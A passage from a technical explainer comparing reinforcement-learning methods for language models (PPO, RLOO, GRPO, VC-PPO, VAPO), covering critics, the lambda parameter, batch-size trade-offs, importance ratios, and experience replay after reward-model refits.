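| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
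| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Critic as baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The third method has a critic but sets $\lambda$ to 1 and leaves out PPO's clipping. It did almost as well as REINFORCE, so the critic wasn't the reason PPO did worse. Bootstrapping is a more likely cause, because in a separate test PPO's reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0. PPO may also have partly failed on the Llama chat task, where its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE. RLOO beat the other methods, but it used more computation because it generated four answers per prompt.

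Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, combines a similar baseline with PPO's clipped update. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four answers get scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so the good answers are 0.5 above it and the bad ones 0.5 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, gives advantages of $+1$ and $-1$. RLOO would give $+0.67$ and $-0.67$, because it leaves each answer out of its own baseline.

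Comparisons determine a learned reward only up to a constant $c(x)$ for each prompt. Subtracting the group's mean suits such a reward because it removes this constant exactly, while a critic has to learn it.

Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01 also give advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, although differences this small may be only reward-model error. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) warn in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that the division can give uninformative groups too much weight, especially when rewards are continuous. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Lambert notes that omitting it gives less weight to hard problems that only one answer in the group solves, and these may be the most useful.

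Without a critic, every token in an answer gets the same credit. In the three-token example, a baseline of 0.5 would give all three tokens an advantage of −0.5, including the first, which the critic rated as an improvement. Good tokens appear more often in good answers, so their credit is right on average, but averaging takes more data.

The policy also learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score. This rarely happens with scores from a reward model, but it is common when a program marks answers right or wrong. For example, if the model solves a problem 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer.

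### Repairing the critic

Most of the evidence in favour of critics comes from maths problems with automatically checked answers. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied why PPO fails when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. Early in training, their 32-billion-parameter model's answers became much shorter and less accurate. The researchers traced this to two problems with the critic.

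The critic started from the reward model's weights, a common practice in RLHF. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished text a lower score. When it serves as a critic, its predictions rise as the text gets longer, so each new token seems to improve the answer. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a rise of 0.01 per token adds about 0.2 to the advantage of an early token but only 0.045 to that of a token five steps from the end. According to Yuan and colleagues, this bias towards early tokens shortened the answers. Their fix is to train the critic on answers from a fixed policy before reinforcement learning starts.

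The other problem came from $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final score has a weight of only $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$ in the critic's target for a token 100 steps earlier, so the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of the critic's own predictions. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets and kept a lower value for the actor's advantages. They call PPO with both fixes VC-PPO.

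On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, plain PPO solved 5.6% of the problems when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens. Pretraining the critic raised this to 29.4%. VC-PPO, which combines both repairs, reached 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The two methods performed about equally well on science questions and programming, so VC-PPO's advantage is specific to the kind of problem that made up most of the training data.

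The actor did best with $\lambda = 0.99$ and much worse with $\lambda = 1$, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found that $\lambda = 1$ worked best. Longer answers probably explain part of the difference, because they make updates noisier. The repaired critic may explain the rest, since bootstrapping does less harm when its predictions are accurate.

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, adjusts the actor's $\lambda$ to the answer's length $l$:

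$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

VAPO, which trains a critic, sets λ to 1 − 1/(0.05l) in the policy's advantage estimates, where l is the answer's length in tokens. λ is therefore 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000, so each estimate covers roughly the next 5% of the answer. VAPO scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no critic, and 5 for plain PPO. Without critic pretraining, VAPO scored only 11.

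Not all of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes from the critic, because VAPO also trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers. Without this imitation training, VAPO scored 54 on AIME 2024, about four points ahead of DAPO. The test has only 30 problems, so four points is about one problem.

### PPO and GRPO at equal compute

Wei and colleagues compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same objective for the actor. In the language-model runs, automatic checks supplied the rewards.

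Their explanation starts from the trade-off between noise and bias. Larger batches average out noise but leave a critic's bias unchanged. If an update uses $B$ answers, its expected cosine similarity to the ideal direction is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity with unlimited data and $\nu$ measures the noise. For example, let PPO have $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and let GRPO have $c = 1$ and $\nu = 400$. With 16 answers per batch, PPO is closer to the ideal direction, at 0.30 against 0.20. With 4,096 answers, GRPO is closer, at 0.95 against 0.79. They are level at about 430.

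The training runs mostly followed this pattern. On maths problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers. With 1,024 or more answers per batch, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On longer tasks, where the model ran commands on a computer for up to 64 turns, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts per batch, and the methods tied at 2,048.

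Longer tasks also favoured PPO in Pendulum, a simple control problem. When PPO relied heavily on its critic, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake it on 5-step episodes, 256 on 25-step episodes and 65,536 on 200-step episodes.

A critic needs extra computation, so runs with equal batch sizes can use different amounts of compute. The critic saved compute only when the budget was small. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less compute.

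This is the most careful comparison so far, but it may overstate how much critics would help in RLHF. The critics received information hidden from the policy, such as reference solutions or the tests used to grade the task, but preferences about tone or helpfulness have no reference solution. The command-line results also come from only one training run per setting.

Of these comparisons, only the one by Ahmadian and colleagues used learned rewards, and its reward models stayed fixed during training. Refitting the reward model would leave a critic's predictions lagging behind the new scores, and the critic might need another round of pretraining. A group baseline uses the new scores immediately, which makes it attractive for a loop that refits often.

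### Why most systems train on fresh answers

According to Lambert, systems commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch of answers before generating new ones. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. PPO and GRPO correct for this with an importance ratio, which compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote it:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

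The actor then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, so $\rho_t = 1.25$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, the gradient is zero because the ratio has passed its upper limit of 1.2. If the advantage is negative, the update still lowers the token's probability. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, the answers were fresh, so the policy had barely changed since generating them. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

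The correction becomes much less reliable as answers age. The exact ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. If each has become 1% less likely, it is about 0.00004. A few answers can then dominate the update. The effective sample size,

$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

shows how much data is left in practice, where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$. If nine answers have a weight of 1 and a tenth has a weight of 20, the batch is worth only about two answers.

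*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicts noisier updates on maths, reasoning and tool-use tasks. Its method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. The method kept training stable even with answers from 128 steps earlier.

Other methods change the ratio itself. Lambert describes one that takes the geometric mean of the tokens' ratios, which would be 1.01 instead of 21,000 in the example above. Another caps each token's ratio at a constant such as 2, which reduces noise but adds a small bias. Such caps are useful even without old data, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

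Language models also need to reuse data less than robots do. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes current practice as overwhelmingly on-policy and notes that new answers require only computation, not interaction with an environment. This argument weakens as tasks get longer. In Wei and colleagues' command-line experiments, generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time.

### Asynchronous training and replay

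In an asynchronous system, which generates new answers while it trains on earlier ones, the policy always learns from slightly old data. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this with learned reward models. Their asynchronous system trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on instruction following 40% faster than a synchronous system did, with the same final performance. Of the algorithms they tried, an online version of DPO was the most robust to old answers, and larger policies were more robust than smaller ones. Their further attempts to save compute reduced performance.

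How old the answers can be depends on the method. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with ordinary on-policy losses when the interval between updates of the generating model is one to four. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) found that using somewhat older samples with GRPO did not make results worse overall.

A replay buffer goes further by using the same answer in several batches. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that simple replay can destabilise training because a language model's policy changes quickly with each step. Its buffer discards answers older than a set age. Each batch contains all the fresh answers plus some old ones, preferably those with large positive or negative advantages. This method beat both GRPO and simple replay on five maths benchmarks with models of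 three sizes.

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) likewise reports results equal to or better than GRPO's on competition maths and programming, using fewer samples. But *ReFlow* (2026) points out that although replay directly reduces the number of answers to generate, it doesn't by itself guarantee better end-to-end training.

These gains may not carry over to learned rewards, which can change when the reward model is retrained, whereas a correct maths answer stays correct. Favouring large advantages could even be harmful, because an answer that the reward model greatly overrates gets a large advantage, and the buffer would replay it more often than an ordinary answer.

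### Stored answers after a refit

When the reward model changes, an old answer has an outdated score and comes from an outdated policy. Importance ratios correct only for the change in the policy, so the system also has to rescore the answer with the new reward model, much as PEBBLE relabels its replay buffer in control tasks.

In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each buffer entry contains the full text, its probabilities under the policy that wrote it, the reward, the step at which the system collected it, and a replay priority. Refitting the reward model leaves the text and old probabilities valid, but the system would have to recalculate the reward and everything that depends on it, including the advantage and any priority based on it.

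With a group baseline, reusing an old answer after the reward model is refit requires rescoring its whole group. Suppose a refit changes the scores of a group's four answers from 1, 0, 0 and 1 to 1, 0, 1 and 1. The mean rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the first answer's advantage before scaling falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although its own score hasn't changed. A buffer that stores answers individually, like Yoo and colleagues', would need to find and rescore the rest of each group.

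Even then, the mean comes from an older policy's answers. If the policy has improved since, an answer that was above average in its group may be below the policy's current average. Generating new answers to the same prompt would give a current baseline, but it would use some of the compute that replay was meant to save. A critic could estimate the baseline from the prompt alone, once it had learned the new reward.

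Rescoring an answer is fast compared with generating it, because the reward model can process a finished answer in one pass, while the policy needs a pass for every token it generates. An asynchronous system can avoid most stale scores by scoring each answer when it reaches the training processors rather than when the policy finishes generating it.

Keeping old answers after refitting the reward model makes less sense if the policy then restarts from its initial weights, as in Bai and colleagues' weekly rounds. The restarted policy may be very unlikely to generate those answers, so the importance ratios would be extreme.
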